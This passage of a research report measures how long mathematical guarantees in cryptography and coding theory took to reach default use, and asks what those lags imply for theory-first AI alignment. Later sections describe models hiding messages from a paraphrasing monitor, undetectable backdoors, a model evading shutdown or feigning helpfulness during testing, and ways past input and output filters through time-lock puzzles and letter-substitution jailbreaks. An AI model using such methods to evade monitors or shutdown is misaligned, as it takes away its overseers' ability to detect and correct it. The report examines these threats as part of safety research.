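| Bluetooth pairing by comparing numbers | 2007 | 2009 | 2018 |
| PINQ | 2009 | 2006, for ideal Laplace noise | 2012 |
| SSH with ChaCha20-Poly1305, OpenSSH's default from 2015 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |

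The flaws had been there from the start, so the guarantee did not hold until they were repaired, at least 3 years after first use for PINQ and 11 for Bluetooth. Each case was chosen for its flaw, so they are not typical. But in 2017 Bluetooth pairing would have looked like a success, because it had been in use for ten years and had a published proof.

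## How long are the lags, and how far does the answer depend on where the clock starts and stops?

The cases that have reached default use took between 15 years (differential privacy) and 71 years (LDPC and polar codes) to get there from a formal definition. The same cases took between 0 and 28 years to go from a practical construction to a first real system.

The table below gives one year for each milestone, even where the evidence only supports a range or a latest possible date. "No" means the milestone had not been reached by December 2026. The last two cases are new here. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate with data that they keep secret from one another, and indistinguishability obfuscation is meant to hide how a program works from the people who run it.

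| Case | Formal definition | Proof of possibility | Practical construction | First real system | Standard | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo codes | 1948 | 1948 | 1993 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
| LDPC codes | 1948 | 1948 | 1996 | 2005 | 2005 | 2019 |
| Polar codes | 1948 | 2008 | 2011 | 2019 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Public-key encryption on the web | 1976 | 1982 | 1977 | 1995 | 1999 | 2016 |
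| Elliptic curves | 1976 | 1982 | 1985 | 2009 | 2000 | 2015 |
| End-to-end encrypted messaging | 1976 | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 2023 | 2016 |
| Lattice-based key exchange | 1982 | 2005 | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Fiat–Shamir signatures | 1984 | 1986 | 1986 | 2014 | 2017 | 2023 |
| Short zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1992 | 2013 | 2016 | No | No |
| Private lookups | 1978 | 2009 | 2011 | 2021 | No | 2024 |
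| General encrypted computation | 1978 | 2009 | 2014 | Test only | No | No |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 | No | 2021 |
| Secure multiparty computation | 1982 | 1987 | 2008 | 2008 | 2023 | No |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | 2001 | 2020 | No | No | No | No |

### Which stretch took longest?

Each history has three periods: research (from definition to practical construction), first adoption (from practical construction to first use in a real system) and spread (from first use to default use). A plus sign marks a period that has not ended.

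| Case | Research | First adoption | Spread | Main cause of the longest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo codes | 45 | 10 | 2 | Missing idea |
| LDPC codes | 48 | 9 | 14 | Computing cost, then neglect |
| Polar codes | 63 | 8 | 0 | Missing idea |
| Public-key encryption on the web | 1 | 18 | 21 | Coordination |
| Elliptic curves | 9 | 24 | 6 | Little demand while RSA worked |
| End-to-end encrypted messaging | 15 | 0 | 25 | Little demand |
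| Lattice-based key exchange | 35 | 5 | 3 | Missing idea |
| Fiat–Shamir signatures | 2 | 28 | 9 | Patent law, little demand |
| Short zero-knowledge proofs | 28 | 3 | 10+ | Computing cost |
| Private lookups | 33 | 10 | 3 | Missing idea |
| General encrypted computation | 36 | 12+ | – | Missing idea |
| Differential privacy | 0 | 2 | 13 | Little demand |
| Secure multiparty computation | 26 | 0 | 18+ | Computing cost |
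| Indistinguishability obfuscation | 25+ | – | – | Missing idea |

Research was the longest stage in nine of the 14 cases. The choice of cases exaggerates this, because three of the nine are timed from Shannon's 1948 paper and two from the question that Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked in 1978.

Missing ideas and computing costs are also hard to separate as causes of delay. Gallager's decoder mostly needed cheaper machines, but short zero-knowledge proofs first needed better mathematics. The proofs then still required "a huge engineering effort", the cryptographer Daniel Wichs told lakshmic5 (2026) in *A Decade in Cryptography Research*, and blockchains drove much of that work.

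Once a practical construction existed, most of the delay came from weak demand or from the number of people who had to act. Web encryption had to wait for online shopping and then for millions of site owners to adopt it, whereas a few companies could switch on lattice-based key exchange. Law was a main cause of delay only for Fiat–Shamir signatures, and even there people had little reason to replace RSA. Law had its most drastic effect after adoption, when the Department of Commerce banned noise from new census statistics.

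These are judgments, and another reader of the same histories might assign some of the causes differently. Medical researchers have studied lags for much longer and have a similar problem. *How long does biomedical research take?* observes that studies have paid little attention to where in the process the delays occur.

### One technology, nine lags

Public-key cryptography alone gives anything from 13 to 56 years.

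| Clock starts | 1995: first browsers with SSL | 2016: half of desktop page loads | 2026: Chrome asks before opening unencrypted public sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970: Ellis's secret proof | 25 | 46 | 56 |
| 1976: Diffie and Hellman's paper | 19 | 40 | 50 |
| 1982: definition of secure encryption | 13 | 34 | 44 |

None of these figures is wrong. The 56-year lag ends on October 21, 2026, when DeBlasio and colleagues announced Chrome's change, an event as definite as the release of SSL. Counting from RSA to the monitors around the Soviet test site gives a lag of only nine years.

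The length of a lag depends much more on which milestone people choose than on how they measure that milestone. For example, more than half of Firefox's page loads used HTTPS on one day in October 2016, and Threatpost reports that the two-week average passed that mark about three months later.

Medical research is often said to take 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found three that reported 17 years, though each measured a different part of the process. One of the three added together other people's estimates for separate stages, and allowing for the spread in one of those estimates gives a range of 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues suspect that the three may agree partly because citation indexes and memories go back only so far. Only one of the 23 papers followed research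 all the way into practice.

The starting point causes at least three kinds of trouble:

- **Secret discoveries.** Starting with Ellis adds six years to the public-key lag. For most purposes the clock should start at publication, because nobody outside GCHQ could build on his proof. But if a company makes a discovery in private and can deploy it in its own products, the private date is the right one.
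- **Forgotten results.** LDPC codes look much quicker if the clock starts with their rediscovery in the mid-1990s. That would be a mistake in a forecast, since a new theory could be neglected in the same way. The 36 years between Gallager's thesis and MacKay and Neal's measurements belong in the lag.
- **Precursors.** Pinsker's 1965 scheme became part of the history of polar codes only because Arıkan later succeeded. Once historians start looking for ancestors, there is no obvious place to stop. The longest lag in Morris and colleagues' review is 306 years, for the electrocardiogram.

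The clock can also start when the need arises. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks why a vaccine might take 17 months when medical research supposedly takes 17 years. Part of the answer is that the 17 months start when the disease arrived, and scientists had already been working on the vaccine methods for decades. A lag measured this way shows how fast people can move in an emergency when most of the science is ready.

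### Endpoints for a safety question

For a question about safety, the most useful clock starts when somebody publishes a formal definition and stops at default use.

A formal definition is a good place to start the clock because people can recognize it when it appears, without knowing which later technology will win, and because there is nothing to prove until it exists. But this leaves out the search for the definition, which can be long and have no clear beginning. It can also be unclear which definition to count from. A strict reader would start the clock for web encryption with Goldwasser and Micali in 1982, which gives a lag of 34 years instead of 40.

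Default use is a better endpoint for the lag than first use because harm can come from whatever the guarantee does not cover. In 2012, banks had used SSL for years, but that did not protect someone reading an unencrypted newspaper site. First use still deserves a separate column because, if only a few organizations run all the systems that matter, their first use may be almost the same event as default use.

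A report of the lag should also give the date when engineers repaired the known flaws and the date when the protection ended, if it did. The repair date matters because people relied on Bluetooth pairing for 11 years before its guarantee held. As an example of protection ending, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3, 2026, that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a common elliptic curve, from March 15, 2027. The NSA had told operators the day before to hurry their move to quantum-resistant methods. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new ones, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Elliptic curves became the default in the mid-2010s, so this use of them will have lasted little more than a decade.

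### The cases that have not finished

Histories of technology suffer from survivorship bias because people tell stories about the ideas that worked and leave out those that did not. For example, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, the roboticist Brooks recalls publishing a robot map-making method in 1985 that took thirty years to start becoming practical. Some of the medical studies have the same problem because they start from a successful treatment or a highly cited paper and work backwards.

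Secure multiparty computation has been used, but is far from the default. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982, and theorists had general solutions by the late 1980s. The first large-scale practical use came in January 2008, when Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains that the European Union had cut its support for the crop, so contracts needed to move to the farmers who could grow it most profitably. Farmers did not want to show their bids to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed beets, and hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been expensive. Three servers therefore acted jointly as the auctioneer, one belonging to Danisco, one to the growers' association and one to the research project.

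The method hides each number in a line. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 5 tons at a certain price.

1. His computer picks a random slope, 3, and takes the line 5 + 3x. It sends the three servers the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.
2. A second farmer wants 4 tons. Her computer picks the slope 2 and sends 6, 8 and 10.
3. Each server adds the numbers it holds, which gives 14, 19 and 24.
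4. These values lie on the line 9 + 5x, so any two servers can work out the total demand, 9 tons, by extending the line back to x = 0.

The real system used remainders on division by a 65-bit prime, so a single server's number was consistent with every possible bid. The guarantee assumed that no two servers would pool their numbers, which would have revealed a farmer's bid. To find the price at which supply met demand, the servers compared total supply with total demand at a middle price, without revealing either, then repeated the comparison in the middle of the upper or lower half of the price range, and so on. With 4,000 possible prices, 12 comparisons are enough. According to *Trading sugar beet quotas* in ERCIM News, there were 1,200 bidders and the calculation took about thirty minutes.

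Bogetoft and colleagues attribute the long wait to the inefficiency of the first general protocols and the public's poor understanding of what the technology could do. They also acknowledge that a cheap electronic exchange was a major attraction, whether or not it was secure. As with web encryption, a change in demand came from outside the field.

Indistinguishability obfuscation has not reached even a first use. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can hide everything about every program except its outputs. They proposed indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one an obfuscated version came from.

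*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that this goal is easy to meet if time doesn't matter. One can list every program of that size in alphabetical order and publish the first one that gives the right outputs, which turns both originals into the same text. The search would take far too long for any useful program, and cryptographers spent almost two decades looking for an efficient method. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with the first efficient method based on well-founded assumptions, a method they posted in 2020.

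"Efficient" is meant here in the theoretical sense. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin (2026), says in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that running one of the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a faster design, but it is still infeasible and relies on less tested assumptions. PSE's *Machina iO* project is trying to make it practical, and its roadmap lists 10 percent of the work as complete.

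One hopeful story in Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) is that obfuscation is roughly where short zero-knowledge proofs were in 2010, three years before Pinocchio. That may be right, but it compares obfuscation with a technique we already know got faster. General computation on encrypted data, first shown to be possible in 2009, is a less encouraging comparison.

### What unfinished cases do to the estimate

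The effect on the estimate is easy to calculate. Take seven separate goals and count each from definition to default use. Three have finished:

- differential privacy, after 15 years
- public-key encryption, after 40
- codes near Shannon's limit, after 57

The median lag is 40 years. Four goals remain unfinished: obfuscation after 25 years, zero-knowledge proofs after 41, multiparty computation after 44 and general encrypted computation after 48.

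Now include all seven. One finished at 15 years, which leaves 6/7, or 86 percent, unfinished. Obfuscation then drops out of the calculation at 25 years, because nobody knows what will happen to it later. That leaves five goals with histories of at least 40 years, and one of them finished at 40. The unfinished share after 40 years is therefore

6/7 × 4/5 = 69 percent.

So the middle value must be more than 40 years, and the only later completion is at 57 years. Statisticians call this a Kaplan–Meier estimate and use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

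Seven goals are far too few for a precise estimate, and the answer depends on what counts as finished. If Apple's private lookups count as the completion of homomorphic encryption, the median lag is 43 years for the finished goals and 46 years when the unfinished ones are included. Leaving out the unfinished goals therefore shortens the estimate by 3 years, compared with 17 years if Apple's lookups don't count.

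The method also assumes that the unfinished goals are no harder than the finished ones, which is doubtful. And it can't account for failures that were never in the table. Zero-knowledge proofs and obfuscation are included because they are famous. A definition from 1985 that led nowhere would have no row, and probably nobody would remember it.

### A comparison with patents

A larger sample would reduce the problem of hand-picked cases. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to link 4.8 million American patents to 32 million scientific papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from the patent, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on.

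Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80 percent of papers cited at least once led to a patent through some chain of citations. Mathematics was the field furthest from patents, at a mean distance of 4.97 citation steps. The mean delay was 6.66 years when a patent cited the paper directly and about 20 years at six steps. Linear interpolation between those delays gives about 17 years for a typical mathematics paper. Jones concludes that discoveries prove useful in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

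That is much faster than most of the cases here. Some of the difference is real, since most mathematics papers that lead to a patent probably make a small improvement to something that already exists, which takes less time than building a new kind of guarantee. But much of the difference comes from what the study counts.

The delays cover only papers that citations link to a patent, so papers not yet linked to one are again missing. The patents run to 2015 and the papers to 2013, so a paper from 2010 could show a delay of five years at most. A citation also doesn't prove that an inventor used the result. Patents cite earlier work largely to show what is legally new, and a chain of six citations can connect papers that have very little to do with each other.

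Above all, patents should be dated separately from products, because the two can be many years apart. MIT received its patent on RSA 12 years before the first browsers with SSL, and the original patents on LDPC codes expired before any product used the codes.

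## What would these lags imply for theory-first alignment?

Critics of theory-first alignment can turn these lags into a simple argument:

1. Mathematical guarantees have usually taken decades to go from a formal definition to default use.
2. AI systems too capable for people to correct may be only a few years away.
3. A guarantee has to be in use before those systems are.
4. A theory that people begin now will therefore probably arrive too late.

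If somebody published a satisfactory definition of safe AI today, the guarantee would reach default use in 2041 with a lag of 15 years, the shortest of the finished cases, and in 2066 with a lag of 40 years. Whether either date is too late depends on the second premise, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

### When might very capable AI arrive?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest dates, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the furthest. Three others come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), an essay (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026) and a debate (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

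| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
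| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that artificial general intelligence exists | Median of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it happens before 2100 |

These are different events, which explains part of the gap. The panel's definition, for example, requires a system to cost at most five times as much as human labor.

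The short forecasts have also changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast relies mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

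Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than actually occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight, though 18 months of results are weak evidence about the 2040s.

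Even on the slow forecast, a 40-year lag would probably be too long. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would reach agreement before 2100, so the chance by 2065 is roughly 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. With a 15-year lag, the theory would have about a three in four chance of arriving first. On the fastest forecasts, even the two years that differential privacy took to reach its first real system could be too long.

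### What do the theory-first groups have so far?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that wants to study a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. Ordinary testing is poor at this because a tester who samples a million conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion.

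Suppose a model fails only when 30 internal signals are all on, and each is on half the time. If the signals are independent, the failure rate is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, and one can calculate this without seeing a failure. But if training has linked the signals so that they always switch on together, the rate is one half. ARC therefore plans to record such structure as training creates it, because obfuscation could make it impossible to find in the finished weights. ARC would then give this structure to the estimator as advice and train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

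ARC's rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. One of its researchers illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. The true share is very close to half, but among the first eight numbers only 1, 4 and 6 qualify, so extrapolating from them gives 37.5 percent. An estimator that follows ARC's rule starts from one half and corrects only for the eight numbers it has checked, which gives an estimate about a billionth below one half.

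The same researcher's 2026 account lists five ingredients that the plan needs:

| Ingredient | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from the weights | Beat sampling on simple networks, averaged over random weights |
| A way to find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as people's requests to a chatbot | A set of technical questions that ARC has barely started on |
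| A mathematical score for good behavior | The most neglected part, with no tests possible for years |
| A test of whether an output looks good for the right reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture |

The estimator is real progress on the first ingredient. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes summary statistics, such as averages and variances, for each layer in turn. However, ARC admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that follow the rule. It has a precise goal for random networks and methods that meet it, but it hasn't reached the first milestone for the trained models that people use.

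Agent foundations, the study of how an idealized agent should reason and choose, has stalled at a similar point. MIRI made it the main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in 2020 that the newer program had "largely failed". MIRI kept a small agent foundations team but didn't try to expand it. MIRI had earlier sought a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has written that it did not find one.

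Other researchers hope to write a formal specification of safe behavior and prove that a system meets it. They also need a mathematical model of whatever part of the world the system affects. Such proofs are already possible for narrow software, such as the verified cryptographic code in Firefox. For a general assistant, nobody has a specification, and a proof would be only as reliable as the model of the world.

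Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that asks for theorems about smaller problems. One is whether AI systems can hide messages in ordinary text. A model could send one bit by writing "big" or "large", and 100 such choices would carry 100 bits. Suppose a monitor paraphrases the text and swaps each of these words with probability f. This is Shannon's bit-flipping channel, and its capacity is 1 − H(f) bits per word. Swapping 11 percent of the words halves the capacity, and swapping half at random reduces it to zero. The calculation doesn't cover messages hidden in the choice of ideas, which is why the fund wants more general limits.

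The fund also asks when people can detect or remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that, if the learning with errors problem is hard, nobody can efficiently detect. Their construction relies on a network with an unusual algebraic structure, and the fund wants to know whether such backdoors require that structure. According to Aaronson, other researchers have since found technical problems in the 2022 paper. He adds that a model might disable a backdoor without finding it, by wrapping itself in code that overrides any shutdown command.

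These problems are further along than the larger agendas because they have definitions and some proofs. But a monitor that caught every hidden message would not make a model's goals safe.

Finding good problems is itself difficult. After several years in the field, Aaronson says he has a collection of examples but no systematic way to apply theory to alignment, and he asks alignment researchers to send him problems. One of his examples is a question from Christiano about a random network with 20 input bits and 10 outputs, where each output is equally likely to be positive or negative. There are about a million possible inputs, and we would expect all 10 outputs to be negative for about one in 1,024 of them, or roughly 1,000. Christiano conjectures that if a network has no such inputs, there is a short, checkable explanation.

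Aaronson doubts it, because a network could avoid those outputs for a reason that nobody can decipher. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have not settled the question. Just stating the question properly took them a whole paper, because some random networks give nearly the same output for every input, and they had to work out which networks the question makes sense for.

### The short history of watermarking

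Aaronson's watermark had a much shorter journey. He proposed it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. For each possible next word, the secret key generates a number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p),

where p is the word's probability. The exponent 1/p is what keeps the model's probabilities unchanged.

If two words are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the larger r. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, whereas r averages 1/2 for words from any other source. In text from another source, the average r over 100 such words would reach 2/3 less than once in 10 million attempts.

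OpenAI shelved the idea, but Google's version was in Gemini by October 2025, so the idea took at most about three years to reach a real system. Neither company needed new hardware, a standard or anyone else's agreement, which suggests an AI company can use a theorem quickly if it wants to. A safety method that made a model slower or less helpful could meet the same commercial objection as the watermark.

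The deployed guarantee also covers only the choice of words. Aaronson would like to watermark the underlying ideas, so that the watermark survives translation and paraphrase, but he doesn't know how to define this formally.

### Is there too little time?

Yudkowsky thinks so. MIRI quotes him as writing in 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He does think the problem is solvable in principle, and has written that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he expects the first serious failure to be fatal, which would deny researchers the many attempts that a science normally gets. He and Soares would prefer humanity to postpone the problem, enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

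Soares distinguishes parallel research, which more people can finish faster, from serial research, in which each idea has to wait for the one before. He thinks theoretical work on alignment is mostly serial. In his toy example, powerful AI is 26 years away and the serial work takes about 25 years. Losing two years would then leave too little time to finish the serial work, even if the world gained 900 researcher-years of parallel work in exchange.

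The histories partly support him. Arıkan needed more than 20 years to get from his first work on cutoff rates to polar codes, and hiring more people would not obviously have helped. But some of the time that seems serial passes only because the right person hasn't heard the question. Cocks and Williamson each found a public-key method within an hour of hearing about the problem.

Defenders of mathematical work give three replies. First, many current experiments on AI safety investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. Shannon's theory, too, was useful decades before anyone reached his limit. Second, the work is cheap, and people who are good at it can't always switch to machine learning experiments. Third, policy might slow AI development enough for longer projects to finish. These are good reasons to fund some theory, but the first two don't answer the argument about lags,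 since they would hold even if no guarantee ever arrived in time.

### Can AI shorten the journey?

The best reply to the argument is that AI will do most of the research. Christiano, who founded ARC, told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution during a period of very rapid progress.

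AI systems have become very good at mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI systems have also settled long-open questions in complexity theory. This counts against Soares's argument, because a machine that works through a chain of ideas in days speeds up even serial research.

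None of these famous theorems appears to have changed a deployed system yet. The Riemann hypothesis implies that whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number balance about as closely as heads and tails in coin tosses. The estimator in ARC's example had already assumed something like this, and programmers who needed the hypothesis could also assume it. Attacks found by AI have had more effect, because they have made companies hurry to replace their cryptography. AI also sped up the formal verification of Zcash's new private pool, which is the nearest thing to a new guarantee.

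How much AI can help depends on the milestone.

**Formal definition.** Alignment lacks an exact question like the one Riemann left. AI can suggest definitions, but it is hard to check whether a definition captures what people want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that alignment research is easiest to automate where experiments or formal methods can check the results. Often, people can check conceptual work only by thinking about it. Even if an AI had proved the 2002 theorem about SSH in a minute, the theorem would still have left out the packet length. A dishonest AI might leave such a gap on purpose. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

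**Proof of possibility.** The time savings are largest here because a proof checker catches an AI's mistakes, and it works equally well if the AI is trying to deceive people.

**Practical construction.** AI can write the software and make it faster, but researchers need computing power to test the methods on real models. If a method needs special chips, as homomorphic encryption may, factories still have to make them.

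**First real system.** A company has to accept the cost. Watermarking suggests that this can take a few years or never happen.

**Standard.** AI attackers can compress years of scrutiny, as the attack on HAWK showed. They can't make rival companies or governments agree.

If a few companies run all the most capable models, they could turn on a guarantee by default through an update. But a developer can't update weights that other people have already downloaded, and a company in another country may see no reason to adopt the guarantee. Only law or an international agreement would cover these cases.

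In the ten histories that reached default use, the median lag from definition to default use was about 41 years. By a rough calculation, the median would still have been 19 years, and the shortest lag 8 years, if the research had taken no time. Counting only up to the first real system lowers the median to between 9 and 10 years. Weak demand caused much of that remaining delay, and a frightening incident could shorten it, as the Snowden disclosures probably did for encryption.

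The AI that could do the research may also arrive very late. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there might be only months when AI is good enough to build the theory and still weak enough for people to correct. During those months, companies could use the same systems to make AI more capable, and Carlsmith warns that they may not give alignment enough computing power or staff. He therefore thinks restraint in building more capable systems remains extremely important even if AI can do the research. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and governments to then reach an international agreement.

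Until then, human theorists can do the most good by working on definitions, because an AI mathematician needs a precise question and nobody can yet trust it to supply one.

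## Where do cryptography and coding theory fail as a comparison for alignment?

In several respects, a guarantee for AI would probably come into use differently from guarantees for ciphers and codes. Most of the differences suggest that the lag would be longer than a forecast based on those fields would predict.

### A goal that nobody can write down yet

Shannon could state the goal of coding theory in one line: the chance that the decoded message differs from the one sent should be as small as desired. Nobody has a comparable formula for an AI that does what people intend. This makes the lag before deployed guarantees longer for alignment, but we can't estimate how much longer from the histories in this report, because those lags are counted from a formal definition.

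The best reply is that researchers can define parts of the goal. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* tries to do this for corrigibility, which means letting people correct an AI or switch it off. It gives the AI several separate scores, including one for whether people can still reach the off switch and another for whether an action destroys future options. According to the proposal, the second score would rule out leaving the switch alone but killing everyone, because that would destroy so many options at once. But somebody has to get a trained network to calculate these scores correctly, and the method takes a lot of resources if it has to cover many values.

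*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* has the more modest aim of controlling what an AI agent can access. It defines security using a game between an attacker and the system, as cryptographers do for ciphers. This definition is usable, but an agent could obey every access rule and still give its user bad advice.

In a comment on *Why Theorems*, an online defense of the theory-first approach, one reader objected that finding the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. The author, who had not yet formulated a theorem to prove, strongly disagreed.

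### A network that nobody designed for proofs

Gallager chose codes that suited his decoder, and RSA's designers chose arithmetic they understood. AI companies choose networks because they perform well, and training then sets billions of parameters. Theorists have to analyze networks that weren't chosen to be easy to analyze, which probably lengthens the lag between theory and deployed guarantees.

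Even a correct theorem about training might not apply to the real process. Another reader of *Why Theorems* imagines a team that proves its AI safe using equations in which training moves smoothly. Real training moves in steps, and in the story one step takes the network to a state the equations ruled out. For example, suppose training is meant to minimize x², whose slope is 2x. If x moves smoothly downhill, it always approaches zero. But if each step subtracts 1.1 times the slope, x becomes x − 2.2x = −1.2x. Starting from 1, it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then about −1.73, getting further from zero each time. Engineers avoid this problem by using smaller steps, but they may not know about every such gap between the equations and real training.

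*A perspective on AI safety* suggests working with networks as they are, by treating the most stable regularities found in experiments as explicit assumptions. Examples include the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training. Researchers would then prove that a defense works if the assumptions hold, and have testers attack the assumptions directly. When a defense failed, they could tell whether the method or the assumption was at fault.

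Cryptographers rely on the assumption that factoring is hard, though nobody has proved it. Alignment researchers could similarly base guarantees on a regularity measured in today's models, which could shorten the lag for narrow guarantees. But factoring is the same problem every year, while the regularity may not hold in the next generation of models. The approach is therefore least reliable for new and more capable systems, where people need it most.

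Researchers do have one advantage, because they can record the whole training process as well as the finished network. The record is enormous, so Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a short summary would always be as useful. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA, in which a large exponent stands for the training record and the remainder of a power, after division by n, stands for the trained model. When n = 33, the remainders repeat every 20 steps, so the exponent 7 gives the same remainder as the exponent 47 whatever number is raised to it. This makes 7 a good summary of 47. But when n is large, nobody knows an efficient way to find such a summary without the factors of n. Real training records may be much easier to summarize, but nobody has proved that they are.

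### One part or the whole system?

A browser maker can replace a key exchange without redesigning the browser, but alignment has no separate component to replace, because whether an AI pursues the right goals depends on the whole network.

A company can put a small filter program in front of its model to block harmful requests and another behind it to check the answers. Vaikuntanathan describes a 2025 result by Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues that a user can get past both filters if the model has more computing power than the filters do. The user hides the request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of work to solve.

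One such puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 33. The person who set the puzzle knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 20 steps and can take a shortcut: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves remainder 4 on division by 20, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. With a much larger number than 33 and enough squarings, the model has time to find the answer but the filter does not. If the answer is the key to an encrypted request, only the model can read the request.

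The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would be expensive. Much cruder tricks work too. Vaikuntanathan mentions an attack on commercial models, including Gemini and DeepSeek, that replaces the letters of a forbidden request with other letters.

This difference makes the lag longer for any guarantee about a model's goals. The best counterargument is that computer security is also a property of whole systems, as Heartbleed showed, and cryptographers made progress by finding parts they could prove things about. Access control might be such a part for AI. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its goals are. How much protection this gives depends on how much access people give their agents, and useful agents tend to need a lot.

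### Failures without a second try

People used PINQ for 3 years and Bluetooth pairing for 11 before anyone repaired the flaws that the proofs for these systems had missed. If people cannot recover from the first serious failure of a very capable AI, researchers have to find such flaws before anyone uses the system, which adds years to the lag.

Failures in cryptography can also be irreversible, since nobody can make a message secret again after an attacker has decrypted it. But the damage from one broken cipher is limited, and designers apply what they learn from it to its successor.

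One reader of *Why Theorems* responds that people who think they have only one try at alignment should work out how to get more. *Why Theorems* does not expect there to be only one, but holds that theory is especially valuable if there are few. Both positions are sensible. People can already study failures in weaker models, which helps as long as stronger models fail in similar ways. If a more capable model fails in a new way, people will have learned less from the earlier tries than they thought.

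Alignment may also require less than a theorem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he doesn't mean "provable" alignment. A method that was only very likely to work could arrive sooner than a proof, but it would be harder to know whether it was good enough.

### An adversary inside the system

An AI system might work against the people who made it, whereas radio noise has no goals and a cipher has none that could lead it to help an attacker. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes the task as setting up an AI, which may be smarter than its makers, so that it does not become their adversary.

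Such a system could undermine the evidence about itself. Aaronson expects that any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful. The company needs to know whether the model will keep acting that way after release or was only telling testers what they wanted to hear. He regards this as a problem of predicting behavior on inputs unlike those in training, which existing theorems barely cover. A hidden shutdown command might not help, because the model could train a second AI with the same goals but no such command.

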